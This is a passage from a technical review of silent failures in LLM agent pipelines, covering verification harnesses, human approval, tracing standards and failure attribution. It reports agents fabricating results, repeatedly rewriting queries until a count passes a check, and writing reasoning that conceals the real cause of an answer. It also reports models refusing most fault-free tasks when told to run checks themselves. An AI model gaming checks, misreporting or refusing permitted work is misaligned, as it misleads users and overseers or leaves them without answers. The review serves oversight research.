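The second version did most of the verification in code. If an answer was a total, an average or a count, the code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. For other answers, the code searched the tools' outputs for the main values and flagged the answer if none appeared. If an answer contained no value to check, the agent had to restate its result. After these tests, a model checked whether the agent had answered a different question. If any check flagged the answer, the agent received an instruction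 and could revise once, so a mistaken flag did less harm than blocking the answer outright would have.

Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the model-based check for a changed question, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Part of the gain may have come from extra help, because the Monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents and could give them directions after an error. Results differed between agents. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

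With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor acted only after a visible error, and a shortened list doesn't produce one, so the Monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Checking the final answer against the tools' outputs could not help much either, because a total calculated correctly from half the rows is consistent with everything the agent received.

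### What an invariant check can see

An invariant is a property that holds for every correct result, such as the count identity. Testing it can produce evidence that is absent from the original response, and requires no judgement from a model. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 84 operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allowed at least one exact check of this kind. The 61 included all 43 search and list operations but none of the five operations that write data.

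The identity misses any error that affects all its queries consistently. Suppose the clinic's database marks 120 patients as "overdue" and another 10 as "overdue, declined test". A tool that matches only the beginning of the label would count 130 overdue patients and 870 others. The sum is still 1,000, so the check passes. The check also passes if an agent omits one of the user's conditions, because the API returns correct results for the shorter query. A check that uses only an API's own results cannot detect records that are false but consistent with each other.

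The identity can also fail when the reported count is correct. If 30 patients have no recorded test date, a database may count them as neither overdue nor up to date, and the two groups will not add up to 1,000. Totals that change between queries cause the same problem. The identity held in all 25 queries to live services, but that is a small sample.

Where a tool has no exact invariant, SilentGuard uses rules learned from earlier good responses, for example that a price is always positive. These rules can be wrong, so when a response breaks one, SilentGuard only issues a warning. On ToolMaze, an independently built benchmark of longer workflows, this version completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 32.7% for the best combination of published methods. It completed 52.5% of tasks without faults, compared with 57.1% for the best published method.

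### Withholding the result

When a result fails an exact check, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the count before the model receives the response and instructs the model not to guess. The harness then accepts only a count from a query that passed the check. After rejecting two answers, the harness itself replies that the count cannot be determined.

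Removing the failed count helps prevent wrong answers. When the harness applied the same rule but left that count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong on average, and 24.8% for the worst model. Agents often kept changing the query until some other count passed, then reported that one. SilentGuard's low figure of 1.7% is partly to be expected, because the identity can expose five of the six faults, and a model is unlikely to report a number it never received. Accuracy on tasks without a fault did not fall, which is the more important result.

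The models also answered far more fault-free tasks correctly when the harness ran the check than when they ran it themselves. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to perform the count check, only 4.5% of their answers on faulted runs were wrong, but they answered just 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, apparently because they refused most of them. With SilentGuard they answered 98.1% correctly. The extra queries roughly doubled the length of faulted runs, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds for the open models.

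### The price in unanswered questions

SilentGuard gave no count in 95.8% of faulted runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The sixth fault, in which the service ignored the word "not", probably caused many of these losses. It rarely made the reported count wrong, but it disrupted the negated queries that the check needs, so SilentGuard withheld correct counts.

After finishing the design, the researchers wrote six new faults and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from runs in which the identity still held. Under one new fault, the service sometimes skipped records. It still gave the right count in 27 of 36 tasks, but SilentGuard withheld all 36 answers.

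This trade-off can be measured by coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a quarter of tasks have a fault of the original six kinds, agents without a safeguard have 90% coverage and 24.6% risk, while those with SilentGuard have 67% coverage and 3.3% risk. In 1,000 tasks, the unguarded agents would give about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones. With SilentGuard, they would give about 640 correct and 22 wrong, so the user would lose about 40 correct answers and avoid about 200 wrong ones.

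On those terms, withholding is better than having no safeguard whenever a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. The case is weaker for lists. On faults that the researchers had not seen during design, withholding cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but also cut correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. Withholding lists is better only if a wrong list does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

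Dip and colleagues also tried a design that carries on. When a count failed its check, the harness recalculated it by another route and released the new figure if it passed a check of its own. On the original faults, this automatic repair gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones, so withholding would be preferable only if a wrong answer did more than 40 times as much harm as a correct one did good. On the six new faults, however, repair gave 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks, compared with 53 for withholding, and the harness marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. Repair therefore makes sense for known faults that the harness can identify, but a team seldom knows in advance which fault it will meet.

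### Human approval

A person can use knowledge that isn't available to any component, such as how many patients a clinic usually writes to. People can also judge whether an action is wise, which an invariant cannot do. But they can judge only what the approval screen shows them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about actions an agent proposed. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, an agent asked to send an auditor only summary totals might attach a file it had built from raw invoices. The file name and recipient would look harmless, and the problem would be visible only in earlier steps.

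| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe actions approved (%) | Legitimate actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Exact action, restriction and full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the estimated difference from the full log, 7.9 percentage points, included zero. Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

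Approval probably works less well in daily use, where unsafe requests are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the result to support an automated alternative.

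In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. This contrast suggests that people are more actively involved when they review a whole plan than when they review one command at a time. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. The reports leave out cases where a person prevented the damage, so they cannot show how often approval works.

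*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends reducing approval requests by blocking actions on a forbidden list, automatically allowing low-risk ones, and asking a person only about the rest. This helps only if the actions are sorted accurately, since a dangerous action classed as low-risk runs without anyone reviewing it.

### Choosing a design for the clinic

Several of these devices would let the clinic's incomplete list through. The query and the list both have the correct form. The Monitor would find 50 rows in the tool's output and get the same number on a recount. A staff member who saw only "Send 50 reminder letters?" would probably approve.

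The harness could catch the error by querying the database for two counts, one of all patients and one of those who are not overdue. The 50 patients on the list plus the 880 who are not overdue make 930, which is 70 short of the total of 1,000. A simpler check would compare the list with a count of overdue patients, which takes only one query. If the tool limited every query to 50 rows and had no way to count, the harness could still detect the error, since 50 overdue patients plus 50 who are not overdue does not equal a total of 50, but it could not tell how many patients were missing.

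Withholding the whole list at that point would be safe but unnecessarily strict, because all 50 patients on it need a letter. The harness could check that each patient is overdue, then send the 50 letters, mark the run as incomplete and alert the staff that 70 patients are missing. This is close to Shore's advice for a batch of transactions. It works because the 50 letters are correct, the missing letters can go out a few days later, and somebody at the clinic can act on the alert.

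If the tool had ignored the "overdue" filter instead, the list would contain 1,000 patients, and 880 of them would get a letter about a test they did not need. The check on individual patients would fail. The pipeline should then stop before the mail step and show both numbers to a member of staff.

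## What a trace records and what it leaves out

Suppose the clinic had none of these checks, and months later a doctor notices that a patient never got a letter. The staff have to reconstruct the run from whatever the pipeline recorded. That record is usually a trace, which holds the steps of one run, their timings and sometimes their inputs and outputs. Engineers use traces to find slow or broken components in large web services, and the format suits that job better than finding a false sentence.

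### Spans and identifiers

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call, with a start time, an end time, a status and a set of named details called attributes. It also records its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span whose operation started it. Software that displays traces uses the parent links to arrange the spans in a tree.

The components of a pipeline often run on different machines, so they need a common way to mark which run a request belongs to. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides one. The caller adds a line called traceparent to each web request, for example:

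`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two digits give the format version. The long string after them identifies the whole trace, and the shorter one identifies the caller's span. The last two digits hold flags, and 01 means the caller may have recorded its part of the run.

If the clinic's harness sends this line with its query, the database service creates a span under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as its parent. If the service calls another service, it passes on the trace identifier but replaces the caller's span identifier with its own. Each component can send its spans separately to a central store, which reassembles them.

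The trace breaks wherever a component doesn't pass the line on. The standard defines the line only for web requests, so if the clinic's pipeline saved its list to a file and a separate nightly job mailed the letters, the letters would belong to a different trace unless a programmer had stored the identifier with the list.

### Names for the details of a model call

Trace Context identifies spans but does not specify what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, has drafted conventions for generative AI. The table shows the main fields in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

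| Operation | Recorded where available | Recorded only if the team opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that responded, settings such as temperature, number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages sent to the model, the model's output, definitions of the available tools |
| Tool call | Name, description and type of the tool, identifier of the call | Values passed to the tool, result |

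By default, a trace contains the length of a prompt but not the prompt itself. It also has fields for an agent's name and version and for the name of the agent's workflow.

These conventions are not final. The page on model calls and its companion, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, are both marked "Development". In June, the monitoring company Datadog's newsletter, *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), reported that OpenTelemetry had moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. As of August 21, that repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release, according to TrueFoundry (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure.

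Some field names have already changed. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields, shows that the count of "prompt tokens" became "input tokens" and that the provider field also got a new name. Anyone searching a year of stored traces may have to look for both the old and new names.

### A trace with no errors in it

With the default settings, the clinic's run might leave a trace like this one (the figures are invented):

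| Span | Parent | Operation | Details | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Workflow "reminder-letters" | | 9.4 | None |
| 2 | 1 | Model call that writes the query | 612 tokens in, 48 out | 1.9 | None |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call to the patient database | | 0.2 | None |
| 4 | 1 | Model call that reports the result | 2,240 tokens in, 9 out | 2.6 | None |
| 5 | 1 | Format check | Passed | 0.1 | None |
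| 6 | 1 | Tool call to the mail service | | 4.5 | None |

Every span is accurate and counts as successful. The database ran the query it received, and the mail service sent the letters it received. A span's status describes whether the operation ended in an error, and the conventions require an error type only if it did. The status does not cover the content of the result, such as whether the 50 rows included every overdue patient.

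The number 50 does not appear in this trace because the default settings leave out the tool's result and the model's output. If the team had chosen to record them, an investigator would see a query that asked for no further pages, a result with exactly 50 rows, and the sentence "50 patients are overdue". Someone who knew the tool's page limit could probably then find the fault quickly. But the correct number, 120, would still be missing because no step computed it.

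The parent links show which operation started which, but not which operation used another's output. Spans 2 to 6 all have span 1 as their parent because the workflow started each of them, so the tree does not show that the model in span 4 worked from the rows returned in span 3.

### Gaps that remain after opting in

The text a model received can differ from the text in the trace. A harness may drop older messages to fit a prompt into the model's context. If the recording software stores the conversation before those messages are dropped, an investigator may conclude that the model failed to act on a warning it never received. OpenTelemetry also allows recording software to shorten messages, so the trace may omit a warning that the model did receive, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that it was never sent. OpenTelemetry's conventions define the input field as the messages provided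 to the model, in the order sent, but they also let an application edit the text before storing it, for instance to remove names.

Versions can be hard to recover from a trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions separate the requested model from the one that responded, so a trace can show that a request for "gpt-4" went to "gpt-4-0613". They list a name for prompts but no version. If someone at the clinic added "fetch every page" to the query prompt in March, the traces from February and April might carry the same prompt name. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness*, an online survey of agent research and tools, recommends labelling each trace with the prompt version and a fingerprint of the agent's configuration.

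When a client library retries a failed call inside a single span, three attempts can look like one slow call. The list of generative AI fields has no field for the number of attempts. A trace can also show two spans for one call if an agent framework and an add-on library both record it, and a reader may mistake the second span for a retry.

No field in the list records where a value came from. The 50 in the model's sentence could have come from counting the rows, from a total in the tool's response or from an example in the prompt. A reader can usually find the source in a short run by comparing texts, but this may be impossible in a run with hundreds of calls and several identical numbers.

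A trace also records operations but not the state of the systems they acted on. Under the conventions, the record of a search should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document retrieved. If somebody edits a document later, its identifier leads to the new text. The clinic's database changes as patients have their tests, so repeating the query in June will not show who was overdue in March. Without the earlier state, a run is also hard to replay. Similarly, when agents share memory, the trace may show that an agent read a note but not which earlier run wrote it, or whether the note was true at the time.

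Finally, the recording can fail. *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The blocked diagnostic tools in Wu's longest incident similarly misled the investigation.

### How much missing inputs matter

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to attribute a failure when part of the trace is missing. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from two teams of agents that research questions on the web and a single agent that fixes software bugs. The researchers placed a program between the agents and the language model to record every request and response without changing the agents.

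Three people who had built such systems labelled each run with the component responsible and the decisive step, defined here as the first point at which failure was inevitable. A GPT-4o judge with tools for looking up individual steps then tried to identify both. It was given the correct answer to each research question and the test results for each bug.

| What the judge could see | Correct component (%) | Correct step (%) |
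|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

The judge found the labelled step in about 67 of the 220 runs when it saw the complete traces, and in about 37 when it saw only outputs. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative improvement in accuracy from outputs alone to complete traces. Removing the extra information lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, which eliminates about 43% of the correct answers.

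Inputs mattered more than metadata for finding the faulty step. The two separate losses add up to more than the combined loss, probably because some information, such as the task instruction, appears in both places. Without seeing an agent's input, a reader cannot tell whether the agent mishandled good information or correctly used bad information. In the clinic, "50 patients are overdue" would look like the model's invention to anyone who could not see the 50 rows.

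Opting in to recording prompts and results may help less than these figures suggest, because TraceElephant's metadata also includes each system's design documents and code, which the OpenTelemetry fields don't cover. The judge, GPT-4o, is also an old model, and a stronger one might make better use of the inputs or be better at guessing them when they are missing. Even with everything available, the judge picked the wrong step in 70% of runs, so missing information accounts for only part of the difficulty.

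An earlier benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs with the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures (about 39 runs) from that record. This is their own assessment of a rival dataset, but in one example they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

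The two benchmarks define a step differently. Magentic-One, one of the web research systems, made about 29 model calls per run in both datasets. But its runs in Who&When stretch to almost 80 steps, partly because that benchmark counts the choice of the next agent as several steps. A method's accuracy at finding the step where the error occurred therefore depends on how finely the recording software divided the run.

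### Storage and sampling

Complete traces take up a lot of space. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Recording the full input to every model call takes far more space, because a harness often resends the whole conversation at each step. If each of 40 steps adds 2,500 tokens, the finished conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the recorded inputs total 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or about two million. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages in each call, preserves the same information in about a twentieth of the space.

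Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces. W3C warns that recording every request becomes prohibitively expensive under heavy load and describes several ways to choose which requests to record. The simplest is to keep a random share, such as one trace in 100. If 20 of 10,000 runs fail silently, the chance that this sample contains none of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Another option is to decide whether to keep a run after it ends, based on its duration or result. A team might keep every run that was slow or ended in an error, plus 1% of the rest. This works well for visible failures but not for silent ones, which take a normal amount of time and end without an error. If the same 10,000 runs include 100 with an error message, the team will store all 100 and an average of 0.2 silent failures. Anyone who studied the stored failures would conclude that silent ones hardly ever happen.

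Components should not choose independently which requests to record. If five services each keep a random 10% of requests, only one run in 100,000 will be kept by all five. The flag at the end of the traceparent line passes the first component's choice to the others, although a service may ignore it, for instance when it is too overloaded to record everything.

A better sampling rule for silent failures would choose which runs to keep based on what they did. A team could keep every run that sent a message, moved money or deleted a file, and every run in which a count didn't match. The clinic's pipeline runs too rarely to need sampling.

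### The privacy of full prompts

The inputs that help most in finding a fault are often the most sensitive part of a trace. The clinic's prompts would contain the names of 50 patients and the fact that each had missed a blood test. Engineers with access to the monitoring system may have no right to read medical records.

For this reason, and because of storage costs, OpenTelemetry advises that recording software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. It considers recording full text on the spans suitable mainly where volumes are manageable and privacy rules are met or do not apply, as in testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. The reference must still work months later, so the text and the trace need the same retention period.

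Chen and colleagues avoided most of the privacy problem by using public benchmark tasks and a web browser with no personal history. They also filtered out file paths and possible identifiers, then checked each trace by hand. A clinic cannot avoid tasks that involve patient data, but it could replace each patient's name with a random code and keep the key elsewhere. An investigator could still count the patients and compare one list with another. Replacing names with hashes, which are strings computed from the names, would protect patients less, because anyone with a list of patients could compute the same strings and match them.

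Redaction can also remove evidence of what caused a failure. If the pipeline had merged two patients who shared a name, a trace without names would not show why the records were combined. Deleting traces after a few weeks, where the law permits it, also protects patients, but the clinic's failure was discovered only after months, when the traces would already have been deleted.

### Judging runs as they happen

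Some teams run automatic evaluators on live traces instead of waiting for a complaint. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* mentions checks that an answer is faithful to its source, that output fits a schema, and that content is acceptable. OpenTelemetry's list has fields for the evaluator's score, a label such as "pass", and a written explanation, so the evaluation can be stored with the run.

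An evaluator could catch some errors that span statuses miss, such as a report of 500 patients when the tool returned 50. In the clinic's actual case, the sentence would pass a faithfulness check because it matches the rows, and the trace would then contain a false number with a favourable verdict. Evaluators also need the text of the run, which the default settings don't record, so a team that keeps those settings would have to store the text elsewhere.

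Huo and colleagues note that the tools that display traces are usually separate from a project's test suite, so developers rarely turn the checks they make while reading traces into automatic tests. The clinic's team, for example, could turn the comparison that revealed the missing letters into a rule that runs on every trace.

### A model's reasoning as a record of its reasons

A trace may include the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This text can give a wrong explanation of why the model made a choice, even without any intent to mislead. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that added misleading cues to questions, for example by changing the order of the answer choices. The models changed their answers but wrote explanations that did not mention the cues.

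The survey also reports a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues that used ordinary questions without planted cues. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, which suggests it constructed at least one argument to fit the answer. This happened at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

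Those figures are encouraging for the stronger models of that time, but the test detects only explanations that contradict each other. A model that made the same unstated assumption in both answers would pass. The survey cites other work in which models reached a correct conclusion even though the written reasoning before it was still wrong. Someone looking for the faulty step could easily blame that reasoning, although it did no harm.

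Written reasoning can affect what an agent does. Kaynar and colleagues (2026) found more fabrication when they removed it. That does not show that the text states the agent's reasons accurately. An agent can also recognise a problem in writing and fail to act sensibly on it. Dip and colleagues found that agents mentioned a warning but still reported a wrong count.

Reasoning text is more dependable as evidence of what had entered the run by a given point. If the model at the clinic wrote "the tool has returned all overdue patients" before its summary, the false assumption was present by then, and later steps could have read it. If the text never mentioned the 50-row limit, an investigator could not tell whether the model had overlooked it or had considered it without writing it down. A better test than asking the model to explain itself would be to give it the same 50 rows with a note that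 more exist and see whether its answer changes.

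## What it means to say that one step caused the failure

Suppose the clinic's staff have a complete trace of the run, with the query, the 50 rows, the model's sentence and the result of the format check. They could still disagree about which step caused 70 patients to get no letter, because "cause" has more than one meaning. Failure attribution benchmarks label one step in each failed run as decisive, but they don't all define "decisive" the same way.

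### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark with a definition based on correcting mistakes. Take a failed run and replace a mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The steps before t stay as they were, and the steps after it adjust so that they are correct too. If the run now succeeds, step t is decisive. When several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts:

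t* = min { t : correcting step t turns failure into success }

In the clinic example, a correct query would have requested every page and returned 120 patients, and the remaining steps would have sent 120 letters. The query is step 1, and no step came before it, so it is the decisive step.

TraceElephant's rule, the first point at which failure is inevitable, takes a similar form in the paper by Chen and colleagues:

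t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

This can move the blame to a later step. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later is supposed to catch such errors, the run is recoverable until the verifier misses it, so the verifier's step is the decisive one.

In the clinic example, whether the two definitions agree depends on what the check in step 4 was for. The original check looked only at the format of the list, and it did that correctly. No later step could go back for the other pages, so failure was inevitable once the query had run, and step 1 caused the failure under both definitions. Suppose instead that the check was supposed to compare the list with a count of overdue patients and send it back if it was too short. The run would then have been recoverable until the check let the list through, so the cause would be step 4 under TraceElephant's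 definition but still step 1 under Who&When's.

*CORRECT* (2025) describes a decisive error as one that makes success impossible, then formally defines it as the earliest step whose correction would change the outcome. These can be different steps, as in the example of the clinic with a faulty completeness check.

The difference depends partly on what each step was supposed to do. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset "responsibility-boundary principles" when several repairs might have rescued a run. These distinguish the step that introduced an error from later steps that only carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. Under that rule, an investigator would probably blame the query even if the check had not worked as it should. Two investigators could agree on everything that would have happened and still name different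 steps because they assigned responsibility differently.

Neither formula works well if taken literally. If all later actions become correct, correcting the first mistake always rescues the run, even if a later step had already fixed that mistake. Zhang and colleagues presumably did not intend this, since they note that not every mistake leads to failure. Under TraceElephant's formula, by contrast, failure would rarely be inevitable before the letters go out, because a language model can write almost anything and might recover by luck until then. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by asking whether a later component was explicitly responsible for the recovery.

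### Two errors and the same fallible model

Who&When's assumption that later steps will be correct matters most when a run contains more than one serious error. Suppose the model in step 3 also writes the clinic's letter and gives the wrong phone number for booking a test. The run succeeds only if all 120 patients get a letter with the right number.

Under Who&When's definition, step 1 is still decisive, because correcting the query also results in a correct letter. The label does not include the wrong phone number. A developer who fixed the query and reran the pipeline would send 120 patients the wrong number.

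Other definitions change one action and let the same system continue. *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error this way, and Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, similarly ask whether correcting a single action would reverse the failure. If the model in step 3 makes the same mistake again, correcting only the query produces 120 bad letters, and correcting only the letter produces 50 good ones. Neither correction alone reverses the failure, so the run has no decisive step. *ReCast* calls its root cause "unique by definition", but that holds only if at least one step qualifies.

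*DCFA* (2026) deals with this by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, so the answer depends on how one measures failure. If the aim is to give patients a usable phone number, correcting the letter helps 50 of them and correcting the query helps none. But if the aim is to tell patients that they are overdue, correcting the query reaches 70 more of them and correcting the letter reaches no more.

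There is also a case for choosing the latest step instead of the earliest. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by having the same model remake the decision and then continue. An unimportant early step can seem to matter, because the model also remakes every later decision, including the one that caused the failure. Shah therefore picks the last step at which remaking the decision still changes the outcome.

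### Splitting the blame in half

Two errors can also share the blame. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, calculates each share by adding the errors one at a time in every possible order. An error's share is the average amount it adds to the failure across those orders.

Either the short query or the wrong phone number is enough to make the run fail. If the query error comes first, it turns success into failure and the wrong phone number adds nothing. If the wrong phone number comes first, it gets all the blame. Averaging over the two orders gives each error (1 + 0)/2, or one half, of the blame.

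In the earlier example, the run fails only if the short query and the faulty completeness check both occur. Whichever error comes first has no effect, and the second turns success into failure, so each error again gets an average share of one half. Shah points out that testing one step at a time is misleading here, because each error looks fully responsible when the other is held in place, and the shares add up to two.

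When two errors are assigned equal shares of a loss, a developer can see that both mattered, but not whether to fix one or both. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example from a simulated payment system in which messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all. A merchant lost $28 because of two message faults, and repairing either would have prevented the whole loss. Each fault had a Shapley value of $14, which is half of what repairing it alone would have saved. If either fault alone had been enough to cause the loss, the Shapley values would also have been $14 each, but repairing only one would have saved nothing.

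Sharma decides what to repair by searching for the smallest set of repairs that together remove the loss. In 70 planted cases where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, this search always found the cause, and testing repairs one at a time never did. Such cases may be uncommon. In 320 simulated episodes where message faults that Sharma had not planted caused losses, 5.6% had a loss that no single repair reduced. That rate depends on the simulator's settings, and the agents were simple programs, not language models.

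### What the theory of causation adds

In law and philosophy, the usual starting point for deciding what caused an event is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, shows where this test fails, using the example of a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Both count as causes if the fire needed both, but neither counts if either alone was enough, because the forest would have burned without it.

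In the second situation, Halpern's definition counts the pair of events as the cause and each event as part of that cause. Earlier versions by Halpern and Pearl counted each event as a cause in both situations, so they did not distinguish between the two.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use one of those earlier versions to give each cause a degree of responsibility. This degree equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

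The measures compare as follows in the clinic's two cases.

| | Short query and wrong phone number | Short query and faulty completeness check |
|---|---|---|
| When the run fails | If either error occurs | Only if both occur |
| Steps whose correction alone rescues the run | None | Both |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Halpern's definition | The pair is the cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
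| What to repair | Both | Either |

Halpern's definition also covers cases where a second error would have caused the harm if the first had not. Suppose the mail tool can send only 50 letters per run and drops the rest. With a correct query, 70 patients would still have got no letter, so the query fails the but-for test. But in the actual run the mail tool dropped nothing, because the list had only 50 names. Halpern allows an investigator to hold such facts fixed. If the mail tool still drops nothing, a correct query leads to 120 letters, so the query caused the failure and the mail limit did not. Knowing the actual cause does not settle what to repair, because the developer has to fix both the query and the mail limit before the pipeline will work.

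All these answers depend on which events the investigator counts as possible causes. *ReCast* considers only a model's actions, so it could never name the database tool's page limit as the cause. When Sharma limited an analysis to the agent's decisions, the analysis necessarily attributed every loss caused by a message fault to the agent, because it had no other candidates. In the $28 case, it found that the agent should have shipped the goods immediately, although the agent had no evidence at that point that the customer's payment had gone through.

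Halpern writes that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful, and he does not claim that his is the one right definition.

### How far people agree

Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the runs in Who&When. The experts divided the runs among themselves and spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling them. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed those until everyone agreed.

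The annotators' instructions differed from the benchmark's formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the guideline told annotators to choose the one whose mistake was most serious, and to "allow for some subjectivity". They then had to choose a step by that agent. The most serious mistake may not be the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run, so some labels may not fit the formal definition.

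Chen and colleagues measured how well their three annotators agreed before any discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step. The final labels were unanimous only because the annotators had talked through their differences.

Agreement looks much lower in MP-Bench, which In, Kim and colleagues describe in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Three experts independently judged every step in 289 runs and could mark any number of steps as causing the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

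In et al. attribute this disagreement to analysts' different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would let them start by writing code. The two therefore disagree about where the run went wrong.

The 16.2% figure makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because it leaves out every step that all three experts considered harmless and gives a step marked by one expert the same weight as a step marked by three. About 65% of the individual marks were on steps that at least one other expert also marked.

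In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations. That is plausible, but they deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which point of view to take, so some of the disagreement may come from experts answering different questions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) told its annotators to choose the earliest step if several mistakes were responsible. Agreement on the step reached 0.91 for the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench and 0.674 for longer programming tasks. Even with this rule, all three annotators chose different steps in some programming runs. Clear instructions seem to help, but long runs remain hard to judge.

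High agreement can also have other explanations. *Failure as a Process* reports agreement scores of 0.78 to 0.94, but its annotators reviewed draft labels written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them towards the same answers.

Agreement between annotators also does not prove that the step they chose changed the outcome. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators, who agreed at 0.78, also corrected the labelled step and let the agent continue. The paper treats the result as evidence that the step contributed to the failure, not that it was the only cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared labels with the agent's chance of success at each point. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 both placed most of their labels where that chance had already fallen or did not change. The comparison involved only one human and 40 runs, 10 of which had succeeded.

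### Repair, specification and answerability

A person who asks for the cause of a failure may want to know which change would have fixed the run, which component broke its specification, or who is accountable. A single label can't be the answer to all three questions. In the original clinic example, the first two questions have different answers.

| Part of the pipeline | Would a change here have fixed the run? | Did it break its specification? |
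|---|---|---|
| Query in step 1 | Yes, by requesting every page | Yes, if its instructions asked for all overdue patients |
| Page limit in the database tool | Yes, by allowing 120 rows | No, if the documentation states the limit |
| Model's sentence in step 3 | No, because the model could not request more pages | Arguably, because the rows did not show that the list was complete |
| Check in step 4 | Yes, by comparing the list with a count and sending it back | No, because its job was to check the format |
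| Mail tool in step 5 | No | No |

Changing the check may well be the best repair, since the revised check would also catch short lists that arise in other ways. But the check made no mistake, so it isn't the decisive step under either benchmark's definition. Developers who looked only at the decisive step for things to fix would overlook it.

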